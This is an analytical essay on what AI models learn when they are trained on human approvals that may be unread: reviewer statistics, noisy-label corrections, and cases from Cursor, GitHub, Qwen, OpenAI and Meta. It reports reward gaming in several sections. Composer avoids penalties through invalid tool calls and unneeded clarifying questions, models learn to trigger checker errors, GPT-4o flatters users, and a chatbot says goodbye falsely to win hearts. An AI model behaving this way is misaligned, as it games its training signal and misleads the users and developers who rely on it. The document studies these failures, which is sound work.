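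An experiment at Google DeepMind explains why studies can reach different answers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online raters whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate, and scored their answers against labels from separate, high-quality human raters. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker was unsure. Without help, raters were correct 71.3% of the time when the fact-checker was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. Showing them the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdicts raised the first figure to 86% but significantly lowered the second. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

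Suggestions improve the labels overall if a × G is greater than (1 − a) × L, where a is the share of suggestions that are right, G is the gain in accuracy on those, and L is the loss on the others. A good model can therefore raise average accuracy while making people worse at catching its mistakes. The overall effect depends on how often the model is right on the particular task, which nobody knows for the New York quotes.

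The form of the help also matters. When raters saw only search results and quoted evidence, without a verdict, their accuracy rose to 79.3% where the AI was right and didn't fall where it was wrong. In a later round, after the raters had gained practice, this help made no significant difference, and showing them the AI's verdicts, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help. Suggestions that help beginners may therefore make the same people less accurate a few weeks into a project.

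On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, and individual raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time. A rater who approved every AI verdict would have produced more accurate labels than a rater who judged the sentences alone. Those labels might be good for training another model, but they would be useless for testing this one, because it would score 100% against its own answers.

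Average accuracy can hide errors that differ between groups of people. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) compared the labels of three models with those of trained sociologists on interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. The models' errors varied with the characteristics of the person interviewed, enough to change the conclusions of later analysis. The models are now old, and no human reviewed their labels. But if reviewers had accepted labels like these, comparisons between groups could have been wrong even with respectable overall accuracy.

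### Whether experts resist better

Schroeder and colleagues caution that online workers may be unusually easy to influence. In other studies, annotators did resist a model's suggestions. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) reports that student annotators corrected many of a model's mistakes, but warns that they might accept more of them as their trust grew. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), researchers labelled posts before seeing the AI's labels and then changed only about 16% of their own. Their final labels still differed from the AI's about half the time. Committing to an answer first may have helped, and they were applying their own criteria. Without an independent reference, though, their disagreement with the AI could reflect either sound judgment or stubbornness.

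In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts checked brain-activity recordings for brief awakenings during sleep. They worked alone first, then revised their annotations using an AI system's suggestions. Judged against a consensus of experts, they couldn't on average reliably tell the correct suggestions from the incorrect ones. When the suggestions were available from the start, one expert checked only those and skipped the rest of the recording. This kind of review can remove false alarms, but it can't find awakenings the AI missed.

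### What evidence would decide it

Neither of the two main experiments could show whether suggestions made the labels more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues had a group that worked without suggestions, so they could show that suggestions changed the labels, but they had no independent reference to check the labels against. Beck and colleagues had expert reference answers, so they could count the errors people approved, but they had no group without suggestions to show how many of those errors similar people would have made alone.

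A decisive experiment would need to randomly assign annotators to label the same examples with or without the model's suggestions. Qualified people who had seen neither the model's answers nor the annotators' would provide the reference labels. The experiment would also need to report results separately for correct and wrong suggestions, as Jain and colleagues did, because a single accuracy figure can hide a fall in the share of wrong suggestions that annotators catch.

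The measured effect of AI help on annotators' accuracy can depend on the reference labels. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI. Against the labels in the public archive that supplied the images, AI help raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. The researchers then asked a panel of one radiologist and two trainees to grade the images independently. The panel considered 23 images indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy against the panel's grades rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, and the main analysis found no significant effect.

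Most of the apparent benefit came from the images the panel couldn't classify. On those images, seeing the AI's answer moved 116 of the students' decisions towards the archive's label and 26 away from it. The AI had been trained on the same archive, so the students may have learned the archive's conventions from it more than how to recognise arthritis. The panel's judgement is imperfect too, since its members often disagreed about the exact grade. Baltay and colleagues conclude only that the measured benefit depends on which experts define the right answer.

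Subjective labels make this harder, because there may be no single right answer. Blind judges can still say which of two labels fits better, as they did for the parsers. For the New York conversations, community workers drew up the list of themes and labelled quotes with them before the experiment began. If their labels cover the same 200 quotes, comparing them with the two sets of majority labels would also help show whether the right count for "Basing decisions on data" is closer to four or to 19.

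## A worked example: what 1,000 approvals teach a model

How much approved labels help or harm a later model depends on how well the reviewers separated good outputs from bad ones. In this invented example, a model produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them bad, and three people each review all of them. A careful reader catches 80% of the bad outputs. A skimmer catches 13.6%, the rate Anthropic measured in its Claude Code experiment. Both wrongly reject an assumed 2% of the good outputs. The third reviewer, a stamper, approves everything.

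| | Careful reader | Skimmer | Stamper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs rejected | 80 | 13.6 | 0 |
| Good outputs rejected | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Outputs approved | 902 | 968.4 | 1,000 |
| Bad outputs approved | 20 | 86.4 | 100 |
| Approval rate | 90.2% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Bad share of approved outputs | 2.2% | 8.9% | 10% |
| J | 0.78 | 0.116 | 0 |

The fractions are averages over many such batches. The careful reader's and the skimmer's approval rates differ by less than seven points, but the skimmer's approved pile has four times the share of bad outputs. The skimmer's rejections also aren't much use as examples of bad work, since 57% of them are good outputs.

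### Training on the approved outputs

Let c be the catch rate and f the false rejection rate. Review multiplies the ratio of bad to good outputs by (1 − c) / (1 − f). This factor is 0.20 for the careful reader, so review cuts the ratio by about 80%. For the skimmer it is 0.88. When J is zero, c equals f and the factor is 1, so review leaves the ratio unchanged.

A J of zero means only that approval is independent of quality. Approval might still depend on something else, such as length, and a model trained on the approved outputs would drift towards whatever the reviewer favoured. The stamper's approvals don't depend on any feature of the outputs, so fine-tuning on them is the same as training the model on its own unfiltered output.

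Such training has almost no effect on average. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each output in the training set, but the model already produces these outputs at these frequencies, so the adjustments cancel. If π(y) is the probability that the model produces output y, the average adjustment is the sum of π(y) × ∇log π(y) over all possible outputs, where ∇ gives the direction in which to change the model to raise a quantity fastest. That sum equals the sum of ∇π(y), which is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. The model still drifts randomly, because 1,000 examples never match its frequencies exactly. A different model trained on the same examples would learn to imitate the first one, including its 10% of bad outputs.

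### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows how often a reviewer makes mistakes can try to correct for them in training. Training usually works by reducing a loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction gets further from the label. Let G be the loss on an output if its true label is "good", and B the loss if its true label is "bad". The developer sees only the reviewer's verdict, not the true label, so *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) substitutes corrected losses, chosen so that the labelling mistakes cancel out on average.

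Call the corrected loss A for an approved output and R for a rejected one. The reviewer approves good outputs with probability 1 − f and bad ones with probability 1 − c, so the corrected losses have to satisfy two equations:

(1 − f) × A + f × R = G

(1 − c) × A + c × R = B

Solving them gives:

A = (c × G − f × B) / J

R = ((1 − f) × B − (1 − c) × G) / J

The correction is mild for the careful reader. An approval counts as 1.03G − 0.03B and a rejection as 1.26B − 0.26G. A rejection by the skimmer counts as 8.4B − 7.4G. The skimmer rejects only about 32 outputs, more than half of them good, and the correction gives each one about eight times its normal weight. The correction is still right on average over many batches, but the result for any one batch depends heavily on which outputs the skimmer happened to reject.

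At J = 0, the correction would require dividing by zero. The left sides of the two equations become identical while the right sides differ, so no values of A and R satisfy both. For the stamper, A would have to equal both G and B.

Natarajan and colleagues assume that J is above zero and that the developer knows the error rates, though in their experiments they tuned the rates instead. Their methods reached over 88% accuracy on one artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted. Part of their upper bound on the trained model's error is proportional to 1/J.

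Reinforcement learning has the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a reward of 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, subtracts the rate of wrong acceptances, and divides by J. With the skimmer's error rates, an approval would become a reward of 1.17 and a rejection a penalty of 7.4. Cai and colleagues warn that dividing by a small number can make training unstable, and offer an alternative that doesn't divide and needs only the false rejection rate. Training is steadier with this method, but the average push towards good answers is still proportional to J and disappears when J is zero.

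Both methods also assume that the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on the content of the output. Cai and colleagues found that their corrections still helped in some tests that broke this assumption. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automated checkers. It reports that the alternative method failed on wrong labels that followed the model's own errors, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. Annotators who accept a model's wrong suggestions produce labels of this kind.

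### Estimating how many outputs are bad

The developer may only want to know what share of the outputs is bad. The rejection rate r equals f + p × J, where p is that share, so p = (r − f) / J. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, where 5.3% tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected estimate was 2.4%.

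If c and f are known, the variance of the estimate from n reviews is r(1 − r) / (nJ²).

| | Careful reader | Skimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate r | 0.098 | 0.0316 |
| r(1 − r) | 0.0884 | 0.0306 |
| J² | 0.608 | 0.0135 |
| Variance × n | 0.145 | 2.27 |
| Typical error with 1,000 reviews | 1.2 points | 4.8 points |

The skimmer would need about 16 times as many reviews as the careful reader for an equally precise estimate, so skimming saves money here only if it is more than 16 times as fast as careful reading. With 1,000 reviews by the skimmer, the 95% range around an estimate of 10% runs from under 1% to over 19%.

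Even that assumes the developer knows the reviewer's error rates exactly. If the developer thought the skimmer wrongly rejected 3% of good outputs instead of the actual 2%, the estimated bad share would fall from 10% to 1.5%. The same mistake about the careful reader would lower the estimate only to 8.8%. When J is zero, the rejection rate equals f whatever the bad share is, so the developer can't estimate the bad share from the rejection rate, however many reviews there are.

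### Agreement among people who aren't looking

A developer who doesn't know the reviewers' error rates might compare reviewers with each other. Two skimmers who make mistakes independently will agree on 76.5% of bad outputs and 96.1% of good ones, or 94.1% overall. Two careful readers will agree slightly less often, 93.3% of the time, because they reject more outputs and so have more chances to differ.

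Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two people would reach by chance, given how often each approves. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Two people who each approve 96.84% of outputs at random would agree 0.9684² + 0.0316² = 93.9% of the time. The skimmers' kappa is (0.9412 − 0.9388) / (1 − 0.9388), or about 0.04, compared with 0.62 for the careful readers. Two stampers agree every time, but their kappa is undefined because chance agreement is also 100%.

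Kappa reveals the skimmers only because their mistakes are independent. If both skimmers rejected the longest 3% of outputs without reading them, and length were unrelated to quality, their kappa would be 1 and their J would be zero.

Paying reviewers to agree with each other can encourage rubber-stamping. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, study schemes that pay people for matching their peers, mainly using the example of students marking each other's essays. Such schemes always have a stable outcome in which nobody does the work, because nobody gains by being the only one who reads. In this example, a careful reader among stampers would match them on 90.2% of outputs, while the stampers would match each other on all of them. Gao and colleagues prefer to compare some verdicts with a trusted evaluator's and pay a flat rate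 for the rest. Against a perfect evaluator, the careful reader would match 96.2% of the time and a stamper 90%, so reading would earn slightly more.

Some statistical methods estimate the true labels and each annotator's reliability together, without reference answers. A simple version takes the majority verdict as provisionally correct, gives more weight to annotators who agree with it, and repeats. If four annotators approve everything and a fifth reads carefully, the majority verdict is always approval, and the careful reader gets the lowest reliability score.

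More sophisticated methods can do better by estimating how each annotator treats each kind of example. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes using these estimates to find "spammers", annotators who answer without effort. This makes someone who approves everything easy to discount. But once the four stampers are discounted, only one informative reviewer remains. With nobody to check her against, the labels can't be used to tell whether she rejected 98 outputs for good reasons or at random. This situation is plausible, since *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) warns that spammers can dominate a set of annotations.

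Real spammers also seem harder to catch than many of these methods assume. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) examined two sets of subjective ratings in which earlier researchers had identified 15% and 19% of the annotators as spammers. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer rather than answer at random. Fleisig and colleagues also added artificial spammers who always gave the most common answer, which would be "approved" in a review queue where most outputs are good. Filters based on agreement mostly failed to find them and often removed honest dissenters instead. One method, which models each annotator's spamming habits, caught these artificial spammers perfectly in one dataset but not in the other.

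Majority voting makes things worse. Five independent skimmers would reject a bad output by majority only 2% of the time, whereas each alone catches 13.6%. Sending back any output that at least one of them rejected would catch 52% of the bad ones, but it would also send back 9.6% of the good ones. The higher catch rate depends on independence, because five skimmers who all miss the same errors catch no more than one does.

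### A reward model that learns from copying

Developers can also infer approval from users' behaviour. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train a reward model on implicit feedback such as copying an answer. It starts from the difficulty that a user who doesn't copy an answer may still have liked it.

Their model of copying is Y = Y* × T. Y is 1 if the user copied the answer, Y* is 1 if the user preferred it, and T is 1 if the user was inclined to give feedback at all. This produces four groups, of which only one ever copies:

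| | Inclined to give feedback | Not inclined |
|---|---|---|
| Liked the answer | Copied | Not copied |
| Disliked the answer | Not copied | Not copied |

The method estimates how likely each uncopied answer is to belong to each of the three other groups. If a user has an estimated 60% chance of liking an answer and a 50% chance of being inclined to give feedback, the chance of a copy is 30%. An uncopied answer still has a 0.3 / 0.7, or 43%, chance of being one the user liked. The reward model learns from that probability instead of treating the answer as bad.

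Wang and colleagues prove that this training is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are right. That condition is hard to meet because the number of copies depends only on the product of the two chances. A 50% chance of liking the answer and a 60% chance of giving feedback would produce just as many copies.

For rubber-stamp review, the bigger problem is the assumption that users copy only what they prefer. In the worked example, this would mean that reviewers never approve a bad output, so the catch rate is 100%. If the method treated approvals as copies, it would count the skimmer's 86 bad approvals and all 1,000 of the stamper's approvals as certainly good. Its adjustments apply only to outputs without an approval, and the stamper approves every output.

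The experiments couldn't expose this weakness because they guaranteed that the assumption held. Wang and colleagues simulated copying from three datasets of explicit ratings and recorded a copy only where the rating was positive. On one dataset, their reward model explained 79% of the variation in the true ratings, compared with 55% for a model that treated every uncopied answer as bad. This is good evidence that the method handles uncopied answers well. The paper leaves false positives, such as misclicks, to future work. But copying without checking differs from misclicking because someone who does it is likely to do it again with the next wrong answer that looks right.

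### Random mistakes and repeated ones

A reasonable objection to this pessimism is that models can learn from very noisy rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning in which each answer's reward has a fixed chance of being wrong. In its idealised setting, the model improves if J is above zero, has no direction if J is zero, and gets worse if J is below zero. As long as J is above zero, noise slows learning but doesn't lower final accuracy. If 10% of the answers to a prompt were bad, training on the careful reader's verdicts would at first remove them about four times as fast as training on the skimmer's.

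Experiments with artificial noise broadly support this. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that randomly corrupting up to 20% of rewards lowered a coding model's score by less than one percentage point, and corrupting 30% lowered it by about two. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 76% after clean training. The skimmer's J of 0.116 corresponds to reversing 44% of verdicts at random, close to the 50% at which there is nothing left to learn. The type of mistake also matters. Gupta and Joshi report one comparison, at a J of 0.3, in which a coding model scored 16.0 when most mistakes were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong approvals. About 83% of the skimmer's mistakes are wrong approvals.

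The objection also depends on the mistakes being random, but people tend to miss the same kinds of error repeatedly. Participants in the emissions experiment did this with errors about the reporting rules.

Suppose each round of training produces a model whose outputs have the same mix as the last approved pile, and the skimmer then reviews 1,000 new ones. One version of the skimmer misses errors at random, while the other always catches the most obvious 13.6% of the original errors and never catches the rest.

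| Bad share of outputs | Misses errors at random | Always misses the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% |
| After 1 round | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| After 5 rounds | 5.6% | 9.6% |
| After 13 rounds | 2.1% | 11.1% |

After one round, the two versions of the skimmer are indistinguishable. The random skimmer needs 13 rounds to achieve what the careful reader does in one. The skimmer who catches only obvious errors removes them all in the first round, then catches none of the rest. This skimmer still rejects 2% of the good outputs, so J on the remaining errors is −0.02 and training slowly makes the model worse.

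Automated checkers that keep making the same error can do much more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", it learned to write useless code and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker made very few mistakes at the start, because the model learned to trigger them.

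Repeated errors don't always do so much harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a coding model with a weak set of tests that accepted the same wrong programs every time. This inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and almost half of the wrongly accepted programs that Zhang audited had real bugs. Yet on new problems the model did only 0.2 points worse than one trained with stronger tests. The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training, so the model doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the weak tests. Training was short and the model was small, but the result fits Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and repeat the error.

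### Choosing between two outputs

A reviewer can compare two outputs and pick the better one instead of approving each separately, but comparing adds no information if the reviewer doesn't look at them. If the skimmer judged each output as before, picked the one that passed when only one did, and guessed when both or neither did, they would choose a good output over a bad one 55.8% of the time. The general formula is (1 + J) / 2, which gives 89% for the careful reader and 50% for the stamper.

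Careless answers partly cancel out when reviewers compare pairs of outputs instead of approving them one at a time. A stamper who always picks the output on the left favours neither good nor bad outputs, provided the developer shuffles the order. With four such stampers and one careful reader, each seeing the pair in an independently shuffled order, the majority would prefer the good output about 65% of the time. With single approvals, the four stampers would form a majority and approve every bad output.

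Careless reviewers are also easier to spot when they compare pairs of outputs. The careful reader, judging outputs one at a time, would approve ten in a row 36% of the time, but an honest reviewer comparing pairs has only about a one in 1,000 chance of choosing the left-hand output ten times in a row. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) reports that comparisons are more robust to inattentive raters than majority votes on single items. It suggests checking whether each rater's choices tend to match the ratings calculated from everyone's comparisons.

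Raters who all used the same shortcut, such as picking the longer answer, would still pass that check, and shuffling the order wouldn't cancel their choices. Pairs also show only which output is better. If both are bad, as in about 1% of random pairs from the worked example, one still wins, and the reward model learns to score it higher than the other.

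## Products that train on what users accept

The reviewers in the worked example knew they were judging outputs, but most people whose approvals reach a training run are just using a product. They press a key to accept some code, ask for the next feature or tap a heart under an answer. Cursor, Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team have all described training models on such signals.

Users react to only a fraction of what they see, so each developer has to decide how to treat the rest. Cursor counts an ignored suggestion in its code editor as a rejection, while Qwen infers no verdict when a user moves on without comment. Counting silence as approval would be the riskiest choice, because people rarely complain about outputs they never looked at.

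### Cursor's reward for an accepted suggestion

Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key or ignores it by continuing to type. The feature handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how the company uses these reactions for training.

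In Cursor's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, an ignored one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, showing the suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, or p − 0.25. The model therefore earns most by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

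The reinforcement learning calculation is valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor keeps releasing new versions to users and collecting their reactions. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The improvement came from leaving out suggestions that people would have ignored.

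This reward depends only on whether users accept the suggestion. Let c again be the share of bad suggestions that users reject and f the share of good ones. The average reward is then 0.75 − f for a good suggestion and 0.75 − c for a bad one, so the difference is c − f, which is J. If users catch fewer than 75% of errors of a given kind, a bad suggestion with that kind of error earns more on average than showing nothing.

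Tab is probably one of the safer places to collect approvals, though, because a programmer who isn't paying attention keeps typing, which counts as a rejection. A permission prompt stops work until the user approves, so inattention leads to approval. Programmers also often know what they were about to write, so they can check a suggestion against it at a glance. That is harder when a long suggestion contains a subtle error, and some people may press Tab out of habit. Jackson and colleagues don't report testing how many accepted suggestions were wrong.

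Earlier products used acceptance data more cautiously. According to Jackson and colleagues, Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot hid any suggestion that scored below 15% on a small statistical model. One of that model's 11 inputs was whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. GitHub (2023) said it used engagement data to fine-tune how Copilot ranked and sorted suggestions. Both methods affect which suggestions people see, whereas Cursor's changes the model that writes them. Other developers can now copy Cursor's approach with an open-source toolkit, described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, that computes rewards from users' accept and reject decisions.

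### From single suggestions to a coding agent

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for Composer, its coding agent. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from user interactions, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

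Cursor compared versions of Composer by giving them to different groups of users. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These measures are better signals than a keypress, because the user has had some time to find out whether the code works. But an edit can stay because nobody read it, and a user who hasn't noticed a fault won't complain about it. If training made Composer's mistakes harder to spot, both figures would improve.

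Training also produced two behaviours that Cursor didn't want. The company originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer therefore avoided a penalty when it made an invalid call on a task it was likely to fail, and training reinforced this behaviour. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Composer also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Some clarifying questions are useful, but the reward didn't limit this behaviour, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

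Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are harder to get away with in a real product than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get work done and are less forgiving, so each exploit becomes a bug report. This argument is convincing for faults that users notice, such as an agent that stops editing files, but it doesn't apply to faults they miss. Neither of Cursor's examples involved users approving bad code.

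Composer gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a defect that appears the following week comes too late for that round of training. Cursor expects longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, since the user will judge a finished result. That result is easy to judge when the user only has to check whether a page loads, but checking whether 2,000 lines of code are secure takes more reading for each verdict, which gives the user more reason to skip the reading.

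### What GitHub collects from Copilot users

GitHub began using data from individual Copilot users for training on 24 April 2026. The change covers the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless the user opts out, and exempts Copilot Business and Enterprise. In its announcement, GitHub lists what it may collect:

- outputs that the user accepted or modified
- the user's inputs, including code shown to the model
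- the code around the cursor
- comments and documentation
- file names, repository structure and navigation patterns
- interactions with features such as chat
- thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) adds that users who don't opt out grant GitHub and its affiliates, including Microsoft, a licence to train AI models on their inputs and outputs. Neither document says what part acceptance plays in training. GitHub might treat an accepted output as a positive label, reward the model for it as Cursor does, or just train on the surrounding code as text.

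The difference between accepted and modified outputs matters most when a user accepts a suggestion and then corrects it. GitHub could train the model on the corrected code, but if it records the original suggestion as accepted, the model learns to repeat the mistake. The announcement lists "accepted or modified" outputs as a single item and doesn't say whether GitHub separates them.

GitHub had already trained on data from Microsoft employees, and it cites higher acceptance rates in several programming languages as evidence that this worked. Better suggestions would raise the acceptance rate, but so would suggestions whose faults are harder to see, and GitHub doesn't report whether the accepted code had fewer bugs. Unread acceptances may plausibly affect Copilot's training, but nothing GitHub has published shows that they do.

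### How Qwen treats silence

Qwen has published much more detail. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an experiment with conversations between the company's senior software engineers and a coding assistant. A second model, Qwen-Plus, labelled each user message as approval of the assistant's previous response, disapproval or neither. The dataset contains 125,528 task records and 535,737 labelled rounds, where a round is one user message and the assistant's complete response.

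The opening message of each conversation only describes the task, but of the later rounds, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Qwen's explanation for the imbalance is that satisfied users usually go straight to their next request, while users who find an error tend to say so.

Qwen's instructions to the judging model do not treat silence as approval. In one example, the assistant finishes a feature and the user replies by asking for a "remember me" option. This counts as neutral, because nothing shows that the user reviewed the feature. "Okay, next let's test Scenario B" is also neutral, since "okay" may only mark a change of subject. A message counts as positive only if the user explicitly accepts the result or makes specific use of it, for example by asking for a new field in the data structure that the assistant has just proposed.

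Counting silence as approval would have raised the dataset's positive share from 3.5% to 80.1%, and about 96% of the positive labels would have come from users who expressed no opinion. If one silent round in ten had contained a bug that the user hadn't noticed, those rounds alone would have outnumbered the genuine approvals by more than two to one.

### What Qwen did with the labels

Qwen compared three ways of training on the conversations. The first was ordinary fine-tuning, which imitated every response equally. The second gave approved responses a weight of 1.2, neutral ones 1.0 and rejected ones 0.8. The third, Span-KTO, trained the model toward what users approved and away from what they rejected.

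Span-KTO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. For each response that a user approved or rejected, it calculates r, the logarithm of how much more probable the response is under the new model than under the copy. Subtracting a running average of r gives a. The loss is then:

- −σ(βa) for an approved response
- −σ(−βa) for a rejected response

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the feedback changes the model. Reducing the loss makes approved responses more probable and rejected ones less probable. The loss excludes neutral responses, so a user's silence can't count as approval.

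Span-KTO did best on all five benchmarks Qwen used. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug repair in real software, it scored 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. On Aone-bench, an internal test, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. The reweighting method gained only one point on SWE-bench Verified.

Most of the useful information seems to have come from rejections. Reducing their influence within Span-KTO made the model worse. In ordinary fine-tuning, removing the rejected responses also produced a worse model than keeping everything, lowering the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%. Qwen's explanation is that rejected responses still contain useful examples of code and language.

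The value of rejections is reassuring because a complaint is much less likely than an approval to come from someone who checked nothing. Users who complain that a button is missing may be wrong about the cause, but they have at least looked at the page.

Treating silence as neutral reduces contamination but doesn't eliminate it. Span-KTO also trains the model to imitate neutral responses, so the model can still learn bugs from them. This imitation should change little on average if the model being trained wrote the responses, as the worked example showed for a reviewer who approves everything, but if another model wrote them, the new model can pick up that model's errors. Qwen didn't test a version that counted silence as approval, so its results don't show how much harm the neutral label prevented.

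Explicit approval can be hollow too. In one of Qwen's examples, an assistant writes a function that calls itself and never stops. The user looks only at its first line and replies that the function looks fine. The instructions classify the message as positive but the user's judgment as unreasonable, and describe such cases as dangerous samples that developers must not use as positive examples.

This safeguard works only if the judging model finds bugs that the user missed. Qwen-Plus marked 98.9% of user evaluations as reasonable, but the paper doesn't compare those verdicts with an independent check of the code. It also doesn't report how many positive messages Qwen-Plus marked as unreasonable.

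Qwen's good results may be partly due to its users, who were professional engineers doing their own work. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used feedback from two public collections of chatbot conversations and got mixed results. Training towards responses that users had praised and away from those they had criticised lowered one model's score on a set of difficult questions from 26.0 to 21.3. Another model improved, though in one comparison only slightly. The labels were also less reliable. On conversations that people had fully annotated, the automatic labelling method correctly distinguished positive, negative and absent feedback only 55% of the time.

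### GPT-4o and answers that please

Some users read an answer and approve it for a bad reason. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The company didn't measure how much the ratings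 contributed on their own. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of these results and later called that the wrong decision.

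The people who gave a thumbs-up had presumably read at least part of the answer. Their approval teaches a model something different from approval given without reading. Suppose half of all answers flatter the user, and flattering answers are right as often as plain ones. One group of users approves 90% of flattering answers and 60% of plain ones, regardless of whether the answers are right. Another group approves 97% of all answers without reading them.

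| | Users who approve what pleases them | Users who don't look | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering answers approved | 90% | 97% | 93.5% |
| Plain answers approved | 60% | 97% | 78.5% |
| Advantage for flattery | 30 points | 0 points | 15 points |
| J for accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

J is zero for both groups, but only the first group's approvals train a reward model to favour flattery. Adding the second group's approvals halves that effect. GPT-4o is therefore evidence that approval can train the wrong behaviour, but not that unread approvals did so. More time to read would help the second group, but the first group would probably enjoy the flattery just as much.

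Researchers at Meta measured this effect more directly in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They trained a reward model to predict which chatbot messages would receive a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages did, and the researchers labelled the rest as negative examples. They then trained three versions of a chatbot with different weights on the predicted hearts, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and gave them to real users.

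| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version learned to say goodbye when users weren't leaving, and in one case did so repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. It also became more cheerful. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

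Because Meta assigned the versions to users at random, this is much stronger evidence than OpenAI's account. The 28% gain amounts to roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages, while the drop in helpfulness affected everyone. Han and colleagues also noticed that the reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, since people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that turns them down. In public chat logs, Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model for answering requests it should have refused.

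### Merged code as a label

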